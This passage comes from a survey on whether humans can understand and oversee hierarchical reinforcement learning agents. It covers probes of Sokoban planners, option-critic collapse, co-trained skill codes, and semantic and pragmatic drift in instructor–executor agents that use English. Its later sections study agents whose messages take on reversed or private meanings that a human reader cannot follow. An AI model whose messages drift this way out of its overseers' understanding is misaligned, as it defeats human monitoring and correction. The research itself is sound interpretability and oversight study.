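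The researchers guessed that for each square of the board, the network might represent the direction in which the agent would next enter it, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. To check, they trained probes on the 32 activations that belong to a square in one layer. A probe calculates a score

lₖ = wₖ·g

for each answer k, where g is the list of activations and wₖ is a learned list of weights. It picks the answer with the highest score: up, down, left, right or never. With five answers, this takes only 160 weights, so the probe has little room to work out the plan by itself. Probes on the network's activations did far better than probes on the picture of the board. Put together, their answers formed connected routes from boxes to targets, before the agent had made the moves.

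Bush and colleagues then changed the agent's plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the weights for "never" to the activations on the short route and the weights for the right direction at the start of the long one. If the network uses these activations to plan, the agent should choose the long route. Depending on the layer, it did so in 90% to 99% of attempts when the route was for the agent itself, and in 56% to 81% when the route was for a box. With random weights, the figures were 28% to 34% for the agent's route and 4% to 32% for the box's.

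Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, showed that a network of the same design could be read without probes. The network has 96 channels, each of which works like a map of the board. By inspecting them one by one, the researchers found 20 that show where boxes will move in a particular direction, 10 that do the same for the agent, and 29 that combine several directions. When they erased the information these 59 channels carried over from the previous step, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while doing it to a random 37 of the 59 lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference wasn't mainly due to the number of channels.

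Researchers also tested the labels by changing the channels for box movement, which made the agent take a different action of their choosing in 86% of cases. Four other networks, trained from different starting points, had the same kind of channels. However, 21 of the 96 channels remained unlabeled.

These results go further than anything reported for unnamed skills. The probes showed where the boxes would go much later in the game, whereas a skill code covers only the current skill. But the researchers had advantages they would not have with most agents. They could guess what to look for, because any plan in Sokoban must move boxes from square to square, and the network stores information about each square in a matching place. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simple version of Pac-Man and in another type of network, but they leave open whether this extends to agents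 in general. For a humanoid robot, it is much less obvious what the probes should look for.

An observer can start studying a hierarchical agent without guessing what to look for, by running the code for one skill and watching what the agent does. Researchers can also probe the agent's networks, as they have done with a sequence model to find subgoals inside it. Unnamed skills therefore make an agent easier to start studying, but people may not end up understanding it better than a flat agent.

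### What a correct label allows

Suppose the label "go to the nearest doorway and stop" passes every test. When the high-level policy chooses code 3, an overseer can predict where the robot will go and clear the way, or veto the skill if a child is sitting in the doorway. The software would then remove code 3 and share out its probability among the others:

μ′(z|s) = μ(z|s) / (1 − μ(3|s)).

If the policy had given codes 3, 5 and 7 probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it would now choose code 5 with probability 0.75 and code 7 with probability 0.25. The overseer can also correct the robot by choosing a code for it, much as Bush and colleagues sent their agent along the longer route.

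A veto works only if no other code leads to the same behaviour. If skills are entangled, the robot might go to the doorway under code 7 instead. The overseer therefore needs correct labels for every code the robot might use in that situation, not just the one to be blocked.

Even then, the overseer does not know why the robot chose the skill. The high-level policy may be responding to the open door, or to a shadow that happened to lie beside it throughout training. The label is correct in both cases, but if the policy is responding to the shadow, the robot may stop choosing the skill when someone moves a lamp. SkillTree's decision tree helps because it shows which measurements lead to which code. Camera images, unlike measured positions, would not provide such a short list of quantities to compare.

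The label also leaves out how the robot performs the skill. The robot may stop at the doorway every time whether it goes round a chair or pushes it aside, and whether it holds the cup upright or spills the tea. An overseer who cares about the tea needs a more detailed label or a separate check on the low-level policy.

### Studies with people

No published study appears to test whether explanations based on learned, unnamed skills help people predict what a hierarchical agent will do. In the closest experiment, described earlier, five people steered robots with one key per skill, but they were controlling the robots rather than predicting their behavior. User studies are uncommon throughout explainable reinforcement learning, appearing in only 55 of the 238 papers that Saulières counted.

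The closest studies of explanations concern other kinds of agent. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) used 20 participants to test summaries of how a team of robots divides up its tasks, and another 21 to test answers to questions about the robots. The participants who received summaries had to work out, for example, which robots could complete a task and whether one task had to come before another. Questions about skills would also be about whole tasks, but the tasks in this study already had names.

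*Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) directly tested how well people predict an agent's actions. Semifactual explanations describe how a situation could have been different without changing the agent's choice. Ninety participants, in three groups, studied nine examples from a simple grid world and then predicted what the agent would do. Those who saw explanations from an existing method, the baseline, were right in 68.62% of cases. They were wrong almost a third of the time about single moves on a grid, so one can't assume that people would correctly predict a robot's skill from a caption.

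In *From Actions to Words* (2025), participants read a text summary or watched a video summary and had to identify whether it described an agent that pursued its goal, one that was short-sighted or one that acted at random. Researchers could easily adapt this task to skills by showing people films of several codes and asking which film matches the label for code 3. This would test whether the label distinguishes that skill from the others, though people could pass without being able to predict what the robot would do in a flat they hadn't seen.

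## What the two levels learn when they are trained together

The option-critic is the clearest case of unconstrained joint training, because the designer chooses only the number of options. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) reported options that looked meaningful. Other researchers have since altered such agents one part at a time, which gives a better idea of what the options were doing.

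### One return for the skills and their boundaries

To learn when an option should stop, the agent estimates two values in each state. Q(s,o) is the return it expects if it continues with option o, and V(s) is the return it expects if it chooses an option afresh. When the agent arrives in state s′ under option o, which stops there with probability β, its position is worth

U = (1 − β)Q(s′,o) + βV(s′).

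Suppose the fetching robot is halfway to the table under code 3, where continuing is worth 0.50 and choosing afresh is worth 0.55. Raising β from 0.2 to 1 increases U from 0.51 to 0.55, so training raises β. If continuing were worth 0.60, training would lower β instead. Training therefore makes an option last longer where continuing it is worth more than choosing afresh, and end sooner where it is worth less.

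The same return trains the actions within each option. When the robot turns left under code 3, that option gets credit for everything that follows, including what later options achieve. A skill trained on its own reward for reaching the doorway would get no credit for what happens afterward.

Bacon and colleagues tested the option-critic in the four-room maze for which Sutton and his co-authors had written exit options by hand. With either four or eight options, the learned options tended to stop near doorways, though nobody had told the agent that doorways matter. When the researchers moved the goal after 1,000 episodes, the option-critic recovered faster than two flat agents, averaged over 350 runs. In Seaquest, an agent with two options used one for sequences with the up button and the other for sequences with the down button.

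This is some of the best evidence that the task reward alone can produce meaningful skills, but it rests on the researchers' reading of a map and a stretch of gameplay. The first goal in the maze was in a doorway, which may explain some of the stopping there. In Seaquest, "goes up" and "goes down" are short descriptions, but a player couldn't tell from them when the submarine would turn round. The Seaquest interpretation also covers only the version with two options, while the agents whose scores Bacon and colleagues reported for four Atari games had eight.

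### Collapse and its remedies

Bacon and colleagues also found that options get shorter during training. If the agent always picks the best option when it chooses afresh, V(s) is the highest of the Q values, so continuing the current option can at best be equally good. Errors in the estimates then make some other option look slightly better in many states. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Termination Critic* that this noise alone can cause an option to stop. Bacon and colleagues added a margin of 0.01, so that training shortens an option only where the alternative is better by more than that.

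In Atari experiments by Harb and colleagues, options without such a margin soon stopped after every step. Their switching cost η acts as a larger margin, so training raises β only where Q − V + η is negative. In Amidar, a game where the player covers a grid of paths while avoiding enemies, an agent with this cost kept the same option for long stretches and switched at some of the intersections. A person might well divide the route there too, though the researchers again judged the options from pictures.

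The cost is hard to set. In Hero, another Atari game, the agent scored 2,625 without a cost and 20,100 with a cost of 0.02. In a second version of the method, which also counts the cost of future switches, the agent scored 0 in Hero with a cost of 0.005. In Asterix, this version scored 700 with a cost of 0.01 and 8,700 with a cost of 0.025. Tuning the cost for the best score also determines how long options last, for reasons that have little to do with whether people can follow the options.

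Harutyunyan and colleagues removed the task reward from the termination rule altogether. Their rule minimises

H(X|o) = −Σ P(x|o) log P(x|o),

the entropy of the state x in which option o ends. An option that always ends at the same doorway scores 0, and one that ends equally often at each of four doorways scores log 4, about 1.39. The calculation pools all starting points. An option that ends somewhere different for each starting point therefore scores badly, even if a person could learn every ending by heart.

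The new rule was tested in the four-room maze with a goal that moved among eight places. The high-level policy could see the goal, but the options could not. Even with the switching cost, the option-critic's options tended to stop either everywhere or nowhere. With the new rule, the options stopped in small areas, though not always in a single one, and the agent learned faster.

This makes it easier to predict where a skill will stop, which is part of what a meaningful skill requires. But the entropy is 0 whenever a skill always stops in the same state, even one in the middle of a room. In a small test, the rule settled on the state the agent visited most, which people may or may not have a name for. The joint training is also no longer unconstrained, because the boundaries have their own objective.

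Options can also collapse the other way, with one of them doing everything. *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020) explains that only the best option in each state gets updated, so it improves while the others fall behind. The paper proposes a termination rule that identifies states where the options behave differently. *Learning Diverse Options via InfoMax Termination Critic* (2020) also changes the termination rule to make options more diverse. As with DIAYN, skills that differ needn't mean anything to people. In November 2026, Ammoura and colleagues proposed another remedy for collapse, a switching cost that can vary with each state and option.

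### Forcing every option to stop

Researchers still use the option-critic, for example to steer mobile robots in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025). Liu and Jing examined whether its learned termination rule is useful. They returned to the four-room maze, with 104 free cells and the goal in a doorway, and trained agents with one, two, four or eight options. In four of the five versions of the maze, moves sometimes went astray or carried the agent to a random cell. They trained 350 agents from different random seeds for each combination of maze version and number of options.

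For comparison, they trained agents that had to choose an option again at every step. They then froze the agents, turned off random actions within the options and calculated the expected number of steps to the goal, cutting episodes off at 1,000 steps.

When every move carried a penalty of 1, agents with a learned termination rule needed an average of 962, 821, 377 and 117 steps with one, two, four and eight options. Agents that chose an option afresh at every step needed 963, 822, 384 and 122. The differences between the two kinds of agent are small enough to be chance. Adding options greatly reduced the number of steps needed, but not because the options lasted for several steps.

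Liu and Jing also tried the original reward, which the agent receives only at the goal, and measured episode length at the end of training. With two options, the learned rule shortened episodes by 12% to 24%. With four it made little difference, and with eight it lengthened them by 11% to 37%. The rule had no consistent effect on neural-network agents in two continuous versions of the maze.

They explain the reversal with a proof. If the termination rule and the high-level policy use the same values, continuing an option never looks better than choosing again. Training therefore pushes the rule toward stopping the option at every step, which is the same as having no learned rule. In practice, the high-level policy sometimes tries an option that looks worse, to learn more about it. The termination rule compares only current estimates, so it can block the attempt.

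In one of their examples, a good option gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise 0, while a bad option always gives 1/2. With probability 1/16, the first two tries of the good option both give 0. The bad option then looks better and the termination rule never ends it, so the agent never discovers its mistake. Over a million steps, an agent with this rule loses at least 15,600 units of reward on average, while one that chooses again at every step loses at most about 890. In other cases the rule helps, because it prevents needless trials when the agent is already using the best option. Blocking trials tends to lose more reward when there are more options to try.

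These agents did about as well, and sometimes better, without any boundaries, so a high score is no evidence that the learned boundaries matter. The boundaries may still fall in the right places, for example where an option stops at a doorway.

### Options as spare copies

Extra options helped for another reason. The original algorithm's settings multiply each estimated advantage by 250 before it changes an option's preferences, so the option commits to an action almost as soon as the action looks good. With four equally likely actions, an advantage of 0.008 raises the probability of the action just tried from 0.25 to about 0.71, and an advantage of 0.032 raises it above 0.999. The option then hardly ever tries the other three actions and can't discover that one of them is better. Early in training, when the estimates are unreliable, the first action to look good is often a wrong one.

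Liu and Jing call this "policy necrosis". They count an option as stuck in a cell if its preferred action there doesn't bring the agent closer to the goal. The table gives their results for agents that received a penalty of 1 for every move, in the version of the maze with the most frequent random jumps.

| Number of options | Cells where every option is stuck | Cells where the agent picks a stuck option although another works | Expected steps to the goal |
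|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.0% | 0% | 959.5 |
| 2 | 36.5% | 17.6% | 875.8 |
| 4 | 15.5% | 32.9% | 509.4 |
| 8 | 3.9% | 42.7% | 220.5 |

A typical option was stuck in about 59% of the cells, whether the agent had one option or eight. But the options got stuck in different cells, so an agent with eight nearly always had at least one that worked, and its larger problem was choosing among them. If the eight options had failed independently, all of them would have been stuck in about 1.5% of the cells. The actual figure was 3.9%, which suggests that they had some failures in common, perhaps because they learned from the same experience.

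To test this explanation, Liu and Jing made two copies of each half-trained agent and had one copy take random actions 10% of the time for the rest of training. They used the original reward and averaged over all five versions of the maze. For agents with one option, the random actions cut the expected number of steps from 307 to 55, and all 350 agents improved. Agents with eight options did about as well without this exploration (56 steps) and slightly worse with it (60). In the neural versions, agents with one option took nearly 1,000 steps without exploration and between 156 and 299 with it.

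If a trained agent's options are spare copies, there may be no good answer to what option 5 is for. All eight options pursue the same goal, and the high-level policy picks option 5 in a given cell because it happens to estimate that it is best there. A full description of the option might be little more than a list of cells. That list would depend on accidents early in training, so a label that fits one agent might not fit another trained from a different seed. Vetoing an option would not achieve much either, because about three of the eight work in an average cell, and several of them may move the agent in the same direction.

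This is an inference, because Liu and Jing didn't test what the options mean. The cells in which an option works might form a region with a simple description, such as the upper left room. The maze also had a single goal, so the agent could manage with one good policy and had little to gain from developing different skills. An agent with many goals might use its options differently. Still, the experiment shows that an agent can use all its options, and perform much better with them, without dividing the work in a way that a person would recognise.

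### A frozen model and a co-trained one

Kobayashi and colleagues compared two ways of training a controller and the network it steers, in stages or both together. The controller switched at the true subgoals only when the network was frozen.

Their grid world has 49 cells, eight of them coloured. In each of the 16 training tasks, an agent must visit six colours in a fixed order. Each order combines three of the same four colour pairs, such as colour 0 followed by colour 1, and each pair counts as one subgoal. In the second environment, a four-legged robot with eight motorised joints walks to coloured areas, and each colour is its own subgoal. The recordings contain the agents' observations and actions, but no rewards or goals.

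The base network first learned to predict the next action and the next observation. In the grid world, probes could then read the current subgoal from its activity, although it had never seen a label for one. Next, the researchers froze the base network and added the controller. At every step, the controller proposes a code z̃ₜ, and a gate βₜ between 0 and 1 determines how far the proposal replaces the old code:

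zₜ = βₜz̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ)zₜ₋₁.

A gate value near 0 keeps the old code, and a value near 1 replaces it with the new one. The resulting code changes the base network's activity about halfway through its layers. During training, the controller can use the whole recording, including later events, to infer where the agent is heading.

The controller learns by minimising

L = Σₜ [−log p(aₜ|o₁…oₜ, z₁…zₜ) + α·KL(N(μₜ,Σₜ) ‖ N(0,I))].

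The first term is large when the steered network gives a low probability to the recorded action aₜ, given the observations o and codes z so far. The second term limits information. The controller draws its proposal from a bell curve with mean μₜ and covariance Σₜ, and KL measures how far this curve is from the standard one. If the code is a single number and the curve has variance 1, KL equals μ²/2, so a mean of 2 adds 2α to the loss and a mean of 0 adds nothing.

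Suppose that α is 0.5 and that a code with mean 2 raises the probability of the recorded action from 0.5 to 0.9 for ten steps. The code adds a penalty of 1 to the loss and reduces the prediction error by about 5.9. While the gate is closed, new proposals have no effect, so the controller can leave them at mean 0, where they add no penalty. Keeping a code therefore adds little to the loss, although the loss contains no penalty for switching.

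When the base network was frozen, the gate learned to be almost fully open or closed. Kobayashi and colleagues tested whether the codes kept their meaning in new situations. They collected the codes that were active when the robot reached the blue area, then imposed them partway through runs with other layouts. The robot reached blue in 36% of these runs, compared with 23% without the intervention. In another test, they imposed the code for one colour right after the robot had reached another, an order that never occurred in training, and success rose from 10% to 24%. The codes influence where the robot goes, but someone who relied on the label "go to blue" would have been wrong in almost two-thirds of the runs in the first test.

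In co-training, the researchers minimised the same loss but updated the base network along with the controller, and the controller usually switched only at the start. In the grid world, both networks began from random weights, so the lack of earlier training could also explain the difference. For the robot, co-training started from the base network that had already learned to predict actions, and the subgoal structure still disappeared. The robot experiment is therefore better evidence that training the two parts together was the cause.

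The researchers then used the codes to learn harder tasks by reinforcement learning. A new policy chose the codes using only past observations, and received a reward of 1 for completing a whole sequence and 0 otherwise. In the grid world, the sequence had twelve colours, and the base network had about a one-in-a-million chance of completing it by choosing its own actions. The agents reached a high success rate when the controller had been trained on a frozen base, but their success rate stayed close to zero over a million episodes when the controller and base had been trained together.

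They also tried a controller that had to switch at every step. At first it succeeded more often than most of the other methods, but it did not improve with practice. In Liu and Jing's maze, by contrast, agents lost little or nothing when no option could last beyond one step. A likely reason for the difference is that the reward here came only after a long series of correct steps. If each code lasts until the agent reaches a subgoal, the twelve-colour task takes about six choices instead of several dozen, which makes it much easier to learn which choices led to the reward.

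This experiment suggests that readable boundaries are compatible with good performance. But the researchers built every task from subgoals, so there was a correct division to find, and the harder task in the grid world used the same four pairs as the training tasks. Tidying a flat doesn't divide into such uniform pieces. Both parts also learned by imitation rather than from a reward. Kobayashi and colleagues advise caution because the setting was so controlled, and leave larger models and tasks for future work.

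### Whether joint training performs better

A common argument for joint training is that it performs better, which might make up for skills that are harder to interpret. *Sub-Policy Adaptation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Florensa and colleagues, 2019) provides some of the best support for this argument. In its method, HiPPO, the high-level policy picks a skill from a numbered list, and both levels learn from the task reward. HiPPO draws the length of each skill at random from a fixed range, so it has no termination rule that could collapse.

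The researchers trained simulated robots to jump over walls, or to collect apples while avoiding bombs. Starting from scratch, HiPPO learned faster than a flat agent and ended with higher scores, while the option-critic failed to learn the tasks. In the apple task, a snake-like robot scored 5.11 with HiPPO and 2.72 with a flat agent, and a four-legged robot scored 3.22 and 2.25. HiPPO still outscored the flat agent when the researchers changed the robots' mass, joints or friction after training. It did poorly if the high-level policy had to choose a skill at every step, so these robots, too, benefited from skills that last.

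Li and colleagues also compared HiPPO with an agent whose skills were frozen. For the apple task, both started with six skills trained to move as far as possible, but the new task penalised speed. The two agents improved at the same rate at first, and then HiPPO, which could adjust its skills, did better. Freezing skills therefore limits performance when they were trained for something else. But adjusting them may make their labels outdated. After this training, "runs forward" might still describe a skill, but someone who remembered how far it used to take the robot would overestimate how far it goes now.

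The skills stayed distinct, at least early in training. The skill in use gave the action the robot took an average probability of 0.31 to 0.44, while the closest other skill gave it about 0.1. This makes collapse into a single behaviour unlikely, though it doesn't show that any skill has a short description. Because each skill runs for a random length of time, a person couldn't tell from any description exactly when it will stop.

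Joint training doesn't have to give both levels the same reward. In Zhang, Yu and Xu (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning by Discovering Intrinsic Options*, the method is called HIDIO. The high-level policy learns from the task reward, and the low-level policy learns from

log q(u|b) − 0.01 log π(a|b,u),

where u is the skill code, b is the robot's behaviour since the skill began, and q is a discriminator's estimate. As in DIAYN, this rewards skills for being distinguishable and for acting randomly, but here the high-level policy chooses the codes and does so several times in an episode.

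Zhang and colleagues do not constrain what a code stands for. They argue that a skill "does not need to be grounded with concrete meanings such as goal reaching". In simulated tasks with rare rewards, such as pushing an object or kicking a ball into a goal, they report that their method had higher success rates than flat agents and two other hierarchical methods. Skills can apparently be useful even if no one decides in advance what they should mean.

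Another approach, advantage-based auxiliary rewards, gives the low-level policy a bonus based on how well the high-level choice turned out. If choosing code 3 was worth 2 more than expected and the skill lasted ten steps, the low-level policy could receive 0.2 for each step. The policy then gets feedback long before the cup reaches the sofa. But the bonus comes from the task reward, so it doesn't determine what code 3 should stand for either.

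HiPPO, HIDIO and the staged training of Kobayashi and colleagues each beat at least one flat agent, although they treat the skills very differently. One explanation is that hierarchy mainly helps agents explore. According to Liu and Jing, Nachum and colleagues in 2019 studied agents that pass goals to a lower level and attributed most of the gain to better exploration by the high-level policy. A robot that keeps to one direction for ten steps gets further than one that changes direction at every step, whether or not people have a name for that direction.

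If exploration accounts for most of the benefit, designers may be able to choose readable skills without losing much performance. NEXUS is consistent with this, since it used named skills and did no worse than flat agents. The choice between joint and staged training then depends more on the skills available at the start. In Li and colleagues' apple task, the old skills were too fast, and adjusting them helped. Kobayashi and colleagues' base network had already learned the subgoals, and training both parts further together destroyed the structure that later made learning possible.

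## Whether instructions in words keep their meaning under joint training

People already know what "go to the doorway" means, whereas code 3 has no meaning until training gives it one. If the fetching robot's high-level policy had to give its instructions in English instead of codes, its owner could read the plan as the robot made it. People could also train the low-level policy on recorded instructions and the movements that carry them out, so that it learns what the words mean before the robot starts learning from reward. Shu and colleagues' Minecraft agent had two-word skill names, which kept their meaning because later training left the old skills unchanged.

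The words are less likely to keep their meaning when both levels keep learning from the task reward, because that reward depends on where the cup ends up and not on what the high-level policy wrote. Researchers call it semantic drift when agents come to use words against their ordinary meaning during training. In *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021) worked out exactly when this happens in a very small agent.

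### A game with two words

In their game, the high-level policy, or instructor, sees a triangle or a square, each half the time, and sends the message "push red" or "push blue". The low-level policy, or executor, sees only the message and pushes either the red or the blue button. The pair gets a reward of 1 for pushing red after a triangle or blue after a square, and 0 otherwise.

Each policy consists of a single number. The instructor sends the right message with probability θ_I, and the executor pushes the button that the message names with probability θ_E. The pair succeeds if both of these happen or if neither does, so the expected reward is

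J = θ_I·θ_E + (1 − θ_I)(1 − θ_E).

Suppose people have taught the executor a little English, so that θ_E is 0.6, but the instructor starts with θ_I at 0.3. The expected reward is then 0.18 + 0.28 = 0.46. Training changes each number according to how much the reward would rise:

∂J/∂θ_I = 2θ_E − 1 and ∂J/∂θ_E = 2θ_I − 1.

At the start these slopes are 0.2 and −0.4. The instructor gains a little from sending the right message more often, because the executor usually obeys, but the executor gains twice as much from disobeying more often, because the message is usually wrong. By the time θ_E has fallen to 0.5, θ_I has risen only to about 0.33. After that the executor disobeys more often than it obeys, so the instructor also does better by sending the wrong message. Both numbers fall to 0 and the reward reaches its maximum of 1, with the meanings of both words reversed. Someone who reads "push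 red" and expects the red button will be wrong every time.

If the instructor starts at 0.5 instead, training at first leaves the executor unchanged. As the instructor improves, obeying soon raises the reward, and both numbers rise to 1. The reward is again 1, but this time the words keep their meaning.

The first proposition of Jacob and colleagues covers all such cases. If θ_I + θ_E is below 1 at the start and training proceeds in very small steps, the words come to mean their opposites. Teaching the executor good English is therefore not enough to prevent the reversal. An executor that obeys 90% of the time will still learn to do the opposite if its instructor starts out right only 5% of the time.

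### One executor for several tasks

Their second proposition adds another task, in which blue is correct for the triangle and red for the square. Each task has its own instructor, but both instructors share one executor. Suppose again that θ_E starts at 0.6, and that both instructors send "push red" for a triangle 30% of the time. Their messages for the triangle are then usually wrong in the first task and usually right in the second. The executor would gain from disobeying in one task exactly what it would lose in the other, so θ_E stays at 0.6 at first. Meanwhile, each instructor learns the right messages for its own task. Obeying then earns more reward in both tasks, and θ_E rises to 1.

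Jacob and colleagues proved that this happens for any starting value the instructors share, as long as θ_E is above 0.5. These conditions are narrow. The two tasks have to be exact opposites, and a policy with a single parameter can't, for example, always push red regardless of the message. The shared starting value also matters. If the first instructor sent "push red" for a triangle 30% of the time and the second did so 70% of the time, each would usually be wrong for its own task, and the same equations would lead to reversed words. The researchers left more general games to later work.

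They also tried the idea in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build an army and attack the opponent's base. An earlier team had recorded 5,392 games played by pairs of people, in which one person wrote instructions such as "attack with dragon" and the other moved the units. The recordings contain 76,045 instructions with matching actions. Two neural networks, an instructor and an executor, first learned to imitate these people, then trained together on a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss or draw. The instructor could choose only from the 500 most common human instructions, so its English stayed well formed, but the executor could still change what it did in response.

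For the version with several tasks, the researchers varied which units were strong against which. Each set of rules had its own instructor, and all the instructors started out identical. The table shows the agents' win rates under the original rules. In two columns, the executor worked with the instructor trained only to imitate people.

| Executor's joint training | Own instructor | Imitation instructor | Own instructor, three times the training | Imitation instructor, three times the training |
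|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules only | 65.7% | 48.4% | 86.9% | 59.2% |
| Original rules and two others | 76.5% | 60.7% | 90.6% | 67.2% |

Before joint training, the pair won 30.3% of its games. Both executors won much more often than that with the imitation instructor, so they must still have understood a good deal of ordinary English. The executor trained on three sets of rules won more often with this unfamiliar partner than the other executor did, but its win rate fell by nearly as much when it lost its own instructor. Some of the fall probably has nothing to do with words, because an instructor that has only imitated people may choose worse strategies.

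In a more direct test, the researchers instructed the executors to build a particular unit and recorded which unit they built. They then added up the probabilities of building each wrong unit across all the unit names. The sum would be 0 for an executor that always built the unit named. It was 2.98 after training on the original rules alone and 1.98 after training on three sets of rules, so the variety of tasks reduced the drift by a third. The researchers don't report this sum for the executor before joint training, when it may already have made some of these mistakes.

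The word "swordman" was especially prone to change meaning. Jacob and colleagues suggest this was because spearmen are slightly stronger overall under the original rules, so an executor that builds spearmen when told to build swordmen wins more often. In the game with two buttons, the reward is the same whether or not the words keep their meaning, but here it may have favoured the wrong meaning.

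### Messages that only the partner understands

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, could measure drift more precisely because they had a correct version of every message. One network translated French image captions into English, and a second translated the English into German. The first network's reward was the logarithm of the probability that the second gave to the correct German sentence. The second learned from the correct German directly. Both had already learned to translate, but nothing in the new training required the first network's output to remain English.

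The table gives their results in BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely the wording of a translation matches a human one.

| Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| First network frozen | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both networks trained, no constraint | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| With a reward for fluent English | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| With rewards for fluency and for matching the image | 23.65 | 27.87 |

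Unconstrained training raised the German score by 8 points and lowered the English score by 15. In one run, the first network wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 cases where a human translator had written "child". For a toddler eating a snack at a table, it wrote "a punk sits sitting sitting next next a airline". The second network's German correctly described a child sitting at a table but wrongly had the child reading a book.

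The fluency reward came from a language model, which scored how plausible each sentence was as English. This made the messages easier to read but didn't ensure that they were accurate. For instance, a message about an old man in a black jacket left out the word "black". The second reward came from a network that judged how well the sentence matched the photograph, and adding it restored the missing word. The two rewards improved the German as well as the English, so in this case making the messages readable did not hurt performance on the task. But the photograph was available only because the messages were captions. A robot's instruction describes something that hasn't happened yet, so it would need some other check.

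Even fluent and accurate messages can carry a private code. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) trained a speaker to describe one of two cartoon scenes so that a listener could pick it out. A speaker that learned from reward alone, with no English to begin with, succeeded 98% of the time with its own listener on difficult pairs of scenes, but only 50% of the time with people, no better than guessing. A speaker that learned to write captions before training on the reward succeeded 82% of the time with its own listener and 62% with people.

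The researchers then limited the speaker to captions that people had written for the correct scene, so every message was good English and true. When training adjusted only the speaker's choice of caption, the listener succeeded 88% of the time and people succeeded 92% of the time. When training could also adjust the networks that processed images for the speaker and the listener, the listener's success rate rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%.

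In one case the speaker sent "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both scenes. A person could only guess which scene was meant, but the trained listener chose correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the message had come to carry an extra meaning for the pair, such as that the hat was yellow or the image was darker. They call this pragmatic drift, where the words are true but the listener infers more from them than a person would.

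This drift could easily happen in a flat with two doorways. The high-level policy might write "go to the doorway" for one and "go to the door" for the other. Both instructions would be correct English and the robot would follow them correctly, but its owner wouldn't know which doorway it was about to go to. One would have to ask people for predictions to find this kind of drift, as Lazaridou and colleagues in effect did, because checking the instruction against the scene would not reveal it.

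They also trained speakers with a frozen listener that had learned from human captions. A speaker's success with this listener was a good guide to its success with people. The two best speakers succeeded with people 86% and 87% of the time, compared with 81% and 86% when the listener had learned alongside them. One of the other speakers did slightly worse than before.

### Freezing the executor

By the equations for the two-button game, if the executor is frozen at θ_E = 0.6, the instructor learns to send the right message every time and the reward stops rising at 0.6. The words can't reverse their meaning, but the executor keeps making mistakes. If θ_E were 0.4 when the executor was frozen, the instructor would learn to send the wrong message every time, which also earns 0.6. Freezing preserves whatever meaning the words have for the executor, even a mistaken one.

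Ahuja, Kopparapu and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals*, used this approach in a simulated three-dimensional world. The agent had to reach a golden apple behind a gate, and it opened the gate by putting an object of the right colour on a sensor. In the two hard tasks, the agent had to choose from several objects and find out which colour it needed before picking one up.

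The data again came from pairs of people, one typing instructions into a chat window and the other controlling the figure. The executor learned to imitate the second person's movements, given the images and the instructions, and the researchers then froze it. The instructor wrote a new instruction every eight steps and learned by minimising

L = w_BC·L_BC + w_RL·L_RL.

L_BC is large when the instructor gives a low probability to what the human instructor wrote at that point. L_RL is the reinforcement learning loss, which makes instructions more likely if they lead to more reward than expected. The two weights w set the balance between writing like a person and reaching the apple.

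The hierarchical agent learned all four tasks, while a flat agent with the same design learned only the easy ones. The flat agent chose the movements itself. It learned from the game's reward and the recorded movements, with predicting the human instructions as an additional training objective. An instructor trained with only one of the two losses learned none of the tasks in the available time. When one loss was weighted a thousand times more heavily than the other, the agent did reasonably well on the easy tasks but failed on the hard ones.

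Ahuja and colleagues point out that the frozen executor prevents the two levels from developing a code of their own, and they describe the instructions as "semantically meaningful". In the 80 episodes they examined, the hard tasks needed more instructions and a greater variety of them. "Drop it" was more common in these tasks, probably because the instructor was correcting the executor's mistakes. "Move back" and "Move forward" were also more common, perhaps because the agent had to look around for the right colour. A reader learns something from "Drop it", but little about what the agent is trying to achieve from "Move back". Each instruction also lasts a fixed eight steps, so it may end before the executor has carried it out.

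The loss that trains the instructor to imitate people may matter as much for readability as freezing the executor. A network trained on recordings can respond usefully to a sentence that no person would write to get that response, and an instructor trained on reward alone could learn to use such sentences. The experiment doesn't show whether it would, because the instructor without the imitation loss never learned the tasks. The researchers also didn't compare their agent with one whose executor kept learning, so we don't know how much freezing it limits performance.

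### Language-model planners and executors

The networks in these experiments learned English only from a modest set of examples. Current language models are trained on vast amounts of text, so joint training might be less likely to change what their words mean. *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a single language model to do the work of both levels. At each turn, the model writes KEEP or SWITCH, then a subgoal in words, then an action. If it writes KEEP, it has to copy out the old subgoal. Like the option-critic, it learns when to switch by comparing the expected return from a new choice with the expected return from continuing. The comparison doesn't take into account whether the agent has carried out the subgoal as worded.

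In ALFWorld, a household simulation in which the agent reads descriptions and types commands, the hierarchical method succeeded in 97.4% of tasks with the larger of two models, compared with 90.8% for the best flat method. With the smaller model, the rates were 95.3% and 86.7%. With that model, the flat method reached 91.1% when it had to write subgoals in the same format, so a good part of the gain came from writing subgoals.

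Peng and colleagues conclude that the agent learned meaningful subgoals from "outcome-only rewards". The training didn't specify which subgoals to write, but it did constrain the agent in other ways. The agent received a reward of 10 for completing a task, lost 0.1 for an answer in the wrong format, and lost a small amount each time it kept a subgoal. Without this last penalty, the smaller model's success rate was 76.6%. Another term in the training objective discouraged the model from moving far from its original behaviour, which probably helped to preserve its English.

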